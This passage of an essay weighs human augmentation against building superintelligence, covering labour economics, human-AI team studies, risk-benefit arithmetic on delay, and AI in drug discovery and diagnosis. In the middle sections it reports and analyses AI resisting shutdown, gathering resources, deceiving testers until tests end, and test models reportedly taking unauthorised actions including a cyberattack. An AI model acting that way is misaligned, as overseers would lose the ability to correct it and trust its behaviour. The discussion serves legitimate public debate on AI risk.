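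He also offered two broader tests, which Stephen Downes quotes with their examples, though Downes thinks this part of the argument is weaker than the general case for moral limits on science. Under these tests, scientists should reject work that would disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. The second test could rule out a theorem-proving machine, but Buchanan objected that it would also rule out almost any research interesting enough to be useful in the next century. The second test is a much better reason not to build a superintelligence than not to build a dictation program, but the objection to superintelligence is then about danger and has nothing to do with whether thinking is a task for people.

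Weizenbaum also gave computer scientists a simpler rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) records: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule is easy to accept, but it places no limit on the use of computers in mathematics, because there is nothing wrong with people proving theorems.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022) applies to all intellectual work. He distinguishes machines that substitute for people, by doing what they already do, from machines that complement people, by letting them do what they could not do before. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. When jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots also rose.

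Wages depend partly on what an employer would lose if a worker left. Suppose a law firm earns $1,000 a day when a lawyer works with a search program, and would earn $200 without her. The firm would pay her up to $800 a day to stay. If it then buys a program that does almost all of her job, it would still earn $1,000 with her but would earn $950 without her, so it would pay her at most $50. She would lose nearly all her bargaining power even though the work is worth as much as before.

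Brynjolfsson thinks this affects politics as well as pay. Nobody can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, and employers can't own the knowledge in their employees' heads, so power has to be shared. But companies can own and copy the knowledge in a machine. A fully automated society could be rich enough to support people who no longer produced anything, but those people would depend on whoever controlled the machines and would have no bargaining power if that support were withdrawn. He calls this the Turing Trap, because Turing's test rewards machines for imitating people. He cites free trade as a warning, since economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers and the winners mostly did not.

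He blames three groups for favouring imitation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker than to redesign a business. Lawmakers in the United States tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He would even out the taxes and pay for more training, but would not slow the technology.

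He also doesn't object to machines that outthink people. He thinks it is often easier, and more valuable, to build a machine that does what no person can, such as scanning billions of web pages, than one that matches ordinary human skills. To show why, he imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and leisure, but they would still have treated disease with incense and chanting. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

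The example shows that copying existing jobs is a poor way to get rich, but it does not show that people have to do the new jobs. If Daedalus had built a superintelligence, it could have invented vaccines and run the factories that made them without employing anyone. A superintelligence would therefore weaken Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more wealth, and make his warning about bargaining power more serious. In 2018, he and two colleagues reported that machine learning could not completely do any of the 950 occupations they had examined, but chatbots could not yet write a legal brief or a computer program.

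### Keeping people at the centre

Klowden, who works on art, and Tao, who works on mathematics, argue that AI should augment human thought, and their case allows for much more capable machines. They regard AI as the latest in a long series of tools for creating, organising and sharing ideas. They think its developers have a moral duty to meet real human needs and to benefit most people instead of a privileged few. They recommend treating AI as a tool or a junior partner for the next few years.

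They also offer a working rule that it is relatively safe to let AI look for mistakes in what people have written, but unsafe to let it produce anything that people or other software cannot check. In Licklider's plan, by contrast, people did the judging. The rule is sensible for unreliable machines, but it places no limit on reliable ones. If a program can check every step of a proof, the rule permits an AI to write the whole proof, and so to outthink every living mathematician.

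In March 2026, Klowden and Tao judged that no AI working entirely on its own could settle deep mathematical conjectures. By early September, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

They consider a future in which AI matches or exceeds experts at everything practical, and they reject three responses to it. The first is to treat mathematics as mere symbol manipulation, so that it doesn't matter who does it. This gives no guidance on which questions to pursue or how to inspire students. The second is to insist that human thought has some special quality no machine can have, but the list of such qualities keeps getting shorter. The third is to hand over all thinking to machines, and they fear that people would then lose the ability to control, or even understand, the machines running their civilisation.

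Klowden and Tao prefer what they call a Copernican view. Astronomers learned that the Earth is one planet among many, but people still care more about what happens here than on Neptune. Similarly, people could accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still give most of their attention to human concerns. Like Williams's defence of caring about humanity, this view gives people a reason to go on valuing their own thinking, but not a reason to prevent a machine from thinking better.

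### Whether the partnership can last

Many builders of AI would reply that augmentation is a passing stage, because a human partner who is much slower and makes more mistakes than the machine eventually becomes a burden. Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he defended partnership for the interim, which he thought might last "10 or 500" years. He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in the history of human thought.

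Chess players have already tried using computers as partners. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, apparently because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer playing alone.

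People could still improve on a computer's chess eight years after Deep Blue's victory. Engines have since become far stronger, and it is hard to see what people now add. Players can consult engines in correspondence chess, and nearly all games between the leading players end in draws.

The best general evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed the differences between these conditions as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

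| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating | +0.19 |

An effect of 0.64 means a typical person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the pair usually did worse than whichever partner was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, with 81 per cent right to its 73, and the pair reached 90 per cent. The result for creative tasks is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance, and only about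 a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

The more accurate a machine becomes, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by checking them. Suppose a machine gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and a person checking them corrects half of its ten mistakes. The person helps as long as they wrongly change fewer than five of the 90 correct answers, or about one in 18. If the machine gets 99 right, the same person corrects half a mistake on average, so they help only if they wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct answers, a limit about eleven times as strict.

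Newer experiments with chatbots have mostly had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested nearly 1,300 members of the public. The chatbots alone named a relevant illness in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, so the machines' lead has probably grown.

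### What supporters of augmentation can answer

They can fairly object that most of these experiments tested a poor kind of partnership, in which the AI typically gave an answer and the person accepted or rejected it. Very few divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it was better at, as Licklider proposed. The doctors in Goh's experiment also had no training in how to use the chatbot, and Engelbart counted training as part of the system. The experiments therefore show that adding a person to a good machine often makes the results worse, but they don't show that this is unavoidable.

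But a division of labour stops helping once the machine is better at every part. Some people hope to avoid this by connecting brains directly to computers. Erler and Müller report that Elon Musk wants such devices to give people superhuman intelligence, but they find it much less clear how the devices would do so. A faster connection would not speed up the brain's own share of the work, so Licklider's arithmetic would still apply.

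Economists sometimes reply, correctly, that people would have work even then, because a machine's time is limited and its owner would use it where it does the most good. But that work could pay very little. If a machine that costs $6 an hour can do a clerk's hour of work in one minute, nobody needs to pay the clerk more than ten cents an hour.

The case for augmentation is stronger where there is no score to maximise. People chose the open prize problems that OpenAI's agents worked on. An AI might choose better ones, but "better" depends on what people want from mathematics, and they may want to decide that for themselves. Similarly, a chess player who wants to play well herself has no use for a machine that plays in her place. Klowden and Tao point out that chess is still thriving, with players using engines to train and to explore new ideas.

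Supporters can also argue that people should stay involved even when their involvement lowers the quality of the work. A loop like Engelbart's, in which people help design each new generation of tools, runs more slowly than Good's loop of machines designing machines. But the people can notice when something is going wrong and stop it. A company that kept people involved might lose to a rival that let the machines run by themselves, so companies would probably need an agreement or a law to keep people in the loop.

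## The case for not building such machines until they are shown to be safe

Supporters of augmentation might want a law to keep people involved in the thinking. Others want the law to stop anyone from building a superintelligence at all, at least for now. They need not believe that thinking is a task for people, and many of them would welcome a superintelligence if they knew it was safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

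1. A machine that outthinks people in every field might have goals that conflict with ours.
2. If it did, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.
3. The harm could be total, because such a machine might kill everyone.
4. Almost none of the people who would bear this risk have agreed to it.
5. So nobody should build such a machine until its builders have shown that it is safe.

### Why people might be unable to correct it

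Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, supports the first two steps with two ideas from earlier writers. One is that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind. The other is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove as many theorems as possible would prove fewer if someone switched it off, and more if it controlled more computers. It might therefore resist its owners without any ill will toward them. Even without a body, it could do harm by paying or persuading people to act for it.

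Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build the next version differently. They could not do this after a failure that killed everyone, so they would have to find the faults beforehand. But no finite number of tests can cover every situation a machine will meet, and a machine clever enough to deceive its testers could behave well until the tests were over. Häggström points out that this makes testing circular, because the testers can trust the results only if they already know the machine is not deceiving them.

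This reasoning shows that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. Amodei finds it too theoretical, and says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has seen something in the laboratory that makes the danger smaller, he should explain what it is. That seems a fair request, especially if the builders have to show that their machine is safe, as the fifth step requires, just as a drug company has to show that a new pill is safe before selling it.

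### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Signatories from opposite sides of American politics include Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

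The two conditions are separate, so even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would continue until the public wanted one. Some signatories put the demand more mildly. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But if nobody can meet that requirement for decades, it will be a ban in practice for that long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes how governments could put such a prohibition into a treaty, allows for that possibility. It also concedes that people would lose some useful AI and that the treaty could create openings for authoritarian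 rule.

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, shows that 30 per cent chose "never", so only about a third shared the signatories' view that development should wait for proof. The poll also found that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

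Of these people, 58 per cent also thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59 per cent thought the same of competing with other countries. So many Americans must see good reasons to build such a machine and still want its builders to wait.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the poll's findings when he said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but his 95 per cent includes people who were unsure and people who were happy for normal business to set the pace. The answers may also be less considered than they look. When the pollsters asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23 per cent rated possible human extinction a *bad* reason. Some of them may have thought extinction unlikely, but others probably misread the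 question.

### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

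Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), stayed at the company but agreed with Coxon about the danger. His personal estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more worried.

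Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful and raise their valuations. That explanation does not fit Coxon, who told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk. Other people's estimates vary enormously. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent and gives the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's as more than 95 per cent. Amodei's estimate covers any catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, including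 one that people cause by misusing AI, whereas Yudkowsky's covers only extinction.

### Doubts about the danger

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who studies black holes, doubts that such a machine is coming soon. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that today's systems can improve parts of themselves, but only while people set their goals. He compares them to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a living cell but have not been able to make them sustain one another. He also doubts that a machine could find a whole new way of thinking, such as general relativity, just by getting better at an existing one. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill us all.

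His argument applies mainly to a machine that improves itself without human help. People might build a dangerous machine together with AI, and Amodei reported in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code. A machine that was good enough at planning, hacking and persuasion could also be dangerous without discovering anything like general relativity. And if Klainerman is right that nobody can build a superintelligence for the foreseeable future, a prohibition would sacrifice fairly little, because it would mostly forbid something nobody could do.

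Other sceptics expect very capable machines but think people can stay in control of them. Koçak and colleagues compare the reasoning of the computer scientist Yann LeCun with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people to find a defence against each new threat. If a hostile AI tried to manipulate you, your own AI assistant would block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

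Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's view is plausible if small failures come before large ones, because people can then learn from the small ones. It is much less reassuring if a machine could hide its faults until it was strong enough to defeat people.

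### How much danger a cure could justify

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing you and your family. No sensible person would accept. But a superintelligence might bring a far larger benefit, so it helps to work out how much danger that benefit could justify.

Suppose Maya has 40 years left to live, and a superintelligence would find cures that gave her 40 more. If people build it now, it kills everyone immediately with probability *p*, so she can expect 80(1 − *p*) years. If nobody ever builds it, she can expect 40. So building now gives her more expected years than never building if *p* is below 50 per cent.

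But she could also wait for a safer machine. Suppose that building now carries a 10 per cent risk, which gives her 72 expected years. If people wait five years instead, she has a 2 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. If she survives, she has had five years and can look forward to 75 more, provided that the machine, which now carries a risk *q*, does not kill her. Counting nothing for the part of the wait she might live through before dying, waiting is better if

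0.98 × (5 + 75(1 − *q*)) > 72.

This is true when *q* is below about 8.7 per cent, so five years of safety research would only have to reduce the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to be worth it for her. If the research halved the risk to 5 per cent, she would gain nearly three years on average by waiting, and if it achieved nothing, she would lose about one.

The result depends on the person. If someone has *L* years left and cures would add *G* years, building is better for them than never building when *p* is below *G* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

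| Years left without the machine | Extra years from cures | Building beats never building if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 8 | 40 | 83% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

An old man with eight years left should be willing to take a much greater risk than Maya, and waiting may be too dangerous for him. If he had a 40 per cent chance of dying within five years, he would do better to take a 10 per cent risk now than to wait that long for a machine with no risk.

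The last row applies to people who want the machine for reasons other than cures. If the machine adds no years to anyone's life, building it leaves each person with 40(1 − *p*) years instead of 40, so no risk is worth taking. Knowledge might still make life better without making it longer. Suppose that answers to the great questions of mathematics and physics made every remaining year of Maya's life 1 per cent better. She should then accept a risk of just under 1 per cent. That is far below Hubinger's estimate, and most people would probably gain much less than 1 per cent from such answers. Prestige and profit are weaker reasons, since the machine's owner gets most of the benefit while everyone else bears the same risk for little or nothing.

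If a rival will build a machine anyway, a company's machine has to be compared with the rival's rather than with no machine. If the rival's machine has a 20 per cent risk and a more careful company's has a 10 per cent risk, Maya can expect 64 years with the rival's and 72 with the careful company's. But the careful company helps her only if building first stops the rival. If both companies build and the two risks are independent, she can expect fewer than 58 years.

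Supporters of the successor view could object that these sums leave out the value of the machines themselves. If greater minds are good in themselves, they might be worth some risk to people. But a machine that escaped its makers' control and killed them might not be the kind of mind anyone hoped to create.

### Bostrom on when to build

Bostrom makes a similar calculation in his 2026 paper on timing, but assumes a far larger benefit. He answers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He therefore compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

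He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without a superintelligence, and 1,400 with one. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit, and falls to 33 per cent if a superintelligence would add only 20 years.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls while people wait. If it starts at 20 per cent and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to build is after about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is more than nine years, and at 5 per cent people should not wait at all. Long waits are worthwhile only when research makes steady but unspectacular progress, because the machine is soon safe enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

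In this model, Maya's five-year wait could never be worthwhile, even if research removed the risk completely. Building now at a 10 per cent risk gives 1,260 expected years, while waiting five years gives at most about 1,240. The main reason is the number of people who die during the wait, rather than how much longer the survivors would live. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so about 12 per cent of people die in those five years, compared with Maya's 2 per cent.

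That seems much too high for a short wait. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year, or less than 4 per cent in five years. If we use that rate and keep the rest of his model, waiting five years is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from 10 per cent to below about 7 per cent. His model therefore makes a delay of a few years look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

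Bostrom's results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, he finds that they should never take a 50 per cent risk that research cannot reduce. Without that discount, they should take it immediately.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly until they can build the machine, then perhaps pause for a few months or years before putting it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the machine itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. If he is right, a prohibition on *development* would prevent the most useful safety research and make the scientific consensus that the signatories want much harder to reach.

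But the plan assumes that people can safely study a machine before releasing it. Nolan reports that AI models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Those models were far from superintelligent. A superintelligence might be dangerous from the moment it was switched on, in which case a pause before release would come too late.

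Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when it ended. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. He concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several of them apply less to an agreement that both sides can check than to a ban in one country.

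### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations count only the years that people now alive can expect to live. At a 50 per cent risk, Maya would be choosing between 40 certain years and a coin toss for either 80 years or immediate death. The averages are equal, but few people would toss the coin. Maya may also care about her children, or about whether the world goes on without her. Häggström suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the poll suggests that most Americans are at least reluctant.

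Bostrom deliberately left out future generations and said he might consider them in later work. Including them could change the answer completely. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, a five-year delay would lose about one part in 200,000 of that future, so waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, showing that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. People who, like Narveson, see no loss in a happy life that never begins will give this argument much less weight.

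Other dangers are a reason to build sooner. A superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague, threats that people would face without its help while they waited. Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* accounts for such dangers and suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Aaronson reasons similarly, and would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter".

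Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, people would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. The risks may not be independent, since one harmless model is some evidence about the next one built in the same way. Even so, a limit makes sense only if it covers the whole project.

### Whose consent

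The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, is a precedent for risking everyone's life without asking. Beforehand, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They thought it extremely unlikely and went ahead. In a report the following year, three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". They had been able to calculate the risk from known laws of physics, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

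A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on this point, because his patient is the whole of humanity and a few companies would be deciding for it. But Häggström doubts that the medical rule can work for everyone at once. If each of eight billion people could refuse, a single objection would stop the machine, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. If people cannot refuse, some will bear the risk without having consented.

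He therefore asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, given with an understanding of the danger. Nobody has such agreement. The poll covered only Americans, and just 16 per cent of them were content for companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible or at the pace of normal business.

Even with a majority vote, it would be hard to say whether the majority may impose its choice on the people who lose. Most of us accept the risk that planes flying over our houses impose on us, because it is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from air travel. A 10 per cent chance of death is far larger, and it isn't obvious that 60 per cent of people may impose it on the other 40 per cent. A vote to wait would also impose a burden on the minority, since people who are already dying could lose their only hope of a cure.

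## Whether the practical benefits require machines that outthink people

Waiting for a safe superintelligence would take away a dying patient's last hope only if nothing less capable could find the cure. By 2026, specialised systems and general-purpose models far short of superintelligence were already finding drugs and diagnosing rare diseases. The practical case for a superintelligence depends on how much it would add to what these machines can do.

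### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and where a drug can attach to it, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, competitors used proteins' sequences to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and biologists regard a score above 90 as roughly equal to a laboratory measurement. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

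In 2023 one team used the predicted shape of a protein involved in liver cancer to find a molecule that attaches to it. This took them 30 days, and they made only seven compounds. The next year biologists in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that fit together. It predicted that a little-known protein, TMEM81, joins two others to form the structure that grips the egg. Male fish and mice without TMEM81 were infertile.

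In both cases people chose the question and ran the experiments. AlphaFold's problem was also unusually well suited to machine learning. It learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had spent half a century measuring, and researchers could check each prediction against a right answer. There is no comparable collection of known cures for Alzheimer's disease. A specialised system does best when people already know what to ask and have plenty of answers for it to learn from, which is much less true of the diseases people understand worst.

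### A lung drug and its timetable

Specialised systems have also produced a drug, though nobody yet knows how well it works. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue slowly fills the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to search gene-activity data for a protein that drives the scarring, and another to design a molecule that would block it, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* explains. The first picked TNIK, and the second proposed molecules that would bond to one spot on TNIK and fill the pocket beside it.

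According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took only about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. It then tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers. In a later trial in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable in that trial, with rare side effects that included liver problems and diarrhoea.

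Doctors track pulmonary fibrosis by measuring how much air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. That is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, so chance may explain much of the difference.

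In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for a year, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Regulators are therefore very unlikely to approve the drug before 2028.

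Insilico's AI systems took about a year and a half to find the molecule it announced in early 2021, so the search must have begun in about 2019. Even if the drug is approved in 2028, the whole process will have taken about nine years. A superintelligence that found the same molecule overnight would have brought the drug to patients only about 18 months sooner. To do much better, it would have had to find a drug that needed less testing or was more likely to work.

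### What a general model can do in diagnosis

The best medical evidence for general ability comes from diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The study turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency patients into a test of diagnosis. A doctor or an AI started with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and too little oxygen in his blood, and could then ask questions and order tests until ready to name the disease. One language model used the case file to answer these requests, and another marked the diagnosis.

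EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of the hard cases, while general physicians were right in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. In the more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

A general-purpose model supplied most of this ability. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a language model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to wasteful tests. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenAI's model o3 with and without these instructions. The model scored 78.6 per cent by itself, 81.9 per cent with one panel of imaginary doctors, and 85.5 per cent with several panels.

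The instructions did more to reduce the cost. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone investigated whether an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons he might have found in the hospital, asked him about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

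Nori and colleagues think AI does so well because medicine is too large for any one person to master. A family doctor knows a little about most diseases and a kidney specialist knows a lot about a few, but a language model can have both kinds of knowledge. This is a good argument for breadth, since a system trained only on lung disease would not have thought of hand sanitiser.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, though. All were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and none worked in a team. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the study's earlier version had denied doctors textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 physicians were too few to support broad conclusions. The *Science* study partly met the first objection by letting some doctors use references, which closed 14 points of the AI's 61-point lead.

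A more serious problem is that every patient in the hard cases was ill, so the cases couldn't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This matters a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache has a brain tumour, and an AI spots every tumour but wrongly suspects one in 5 per cent of the other patients. Out of 1,000 people, it would send about 51 for a scan, and 50 of them would have no tumour.

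ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) warns that success in a simulation may not carry over to everyday care. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's older model o1 already outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases.

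None of these systems is a superintelligence, despite the title of Microsoft's announcement. They show that broad medical knowledge is useful, but a machine can have that knowledge without surpassing people at history, persuasion or weapons design. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a healthcare model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic are developing, which would cover medicine broadly but need not cover other fields. Diagnosis also helps mainly when a treatment exists. A patient who learns sooner that he has pulmonary fibrosis, for example, still needs a drug like rentosertib.

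### How much better thinking would speed up medicine

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for the thinking and seven for the trials. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take seven years. But a better thinker could also choose better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials now reaches patients. If better thinking raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs.

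To compare the two effects, imagine that researchers can test only one drug at a time for a disease and keep trying until one works. They need ten attempts on average if each drug has a 10 per cent chance of working, and two if the chance is 50 per cent.

| | Years per attempt | Average attempts | Average wait for a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| Instant thinking, no better choices | 7 | 10 | 70 years |
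| Thinking as slow as now, better choices | 10 | 2 | 20 years |
| Instant thinking and better choices | 7 | 2 | 14 years |

Real waits are much shorter because companies test many drugs at once and abandon most failures early. But the table shows why the quality of thinking matters more than its speed. Amodei's hope for a century of progress in a decade depends heavily on machines that make better choices about what to test, since a machine that only thought faster would still have to wait for trials.

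Researchers can already choose better drug targets without a superintelligence. Eric Minikel and colleagues compared records of past drugs with genetic data and reported in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked its target to the disease.

So far, specialised AI seems to have helped researchers design better drug molecules but not choose better targets for them. In another 2024 paper, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 trials, which mostly test safety. That is well above the usual rate, though the numbers were small. Only about 40 per cent passed Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in patients, and that is about average. A molecule can block its target protein perfectly and still fail at this stage if the patients' illness has another cause.

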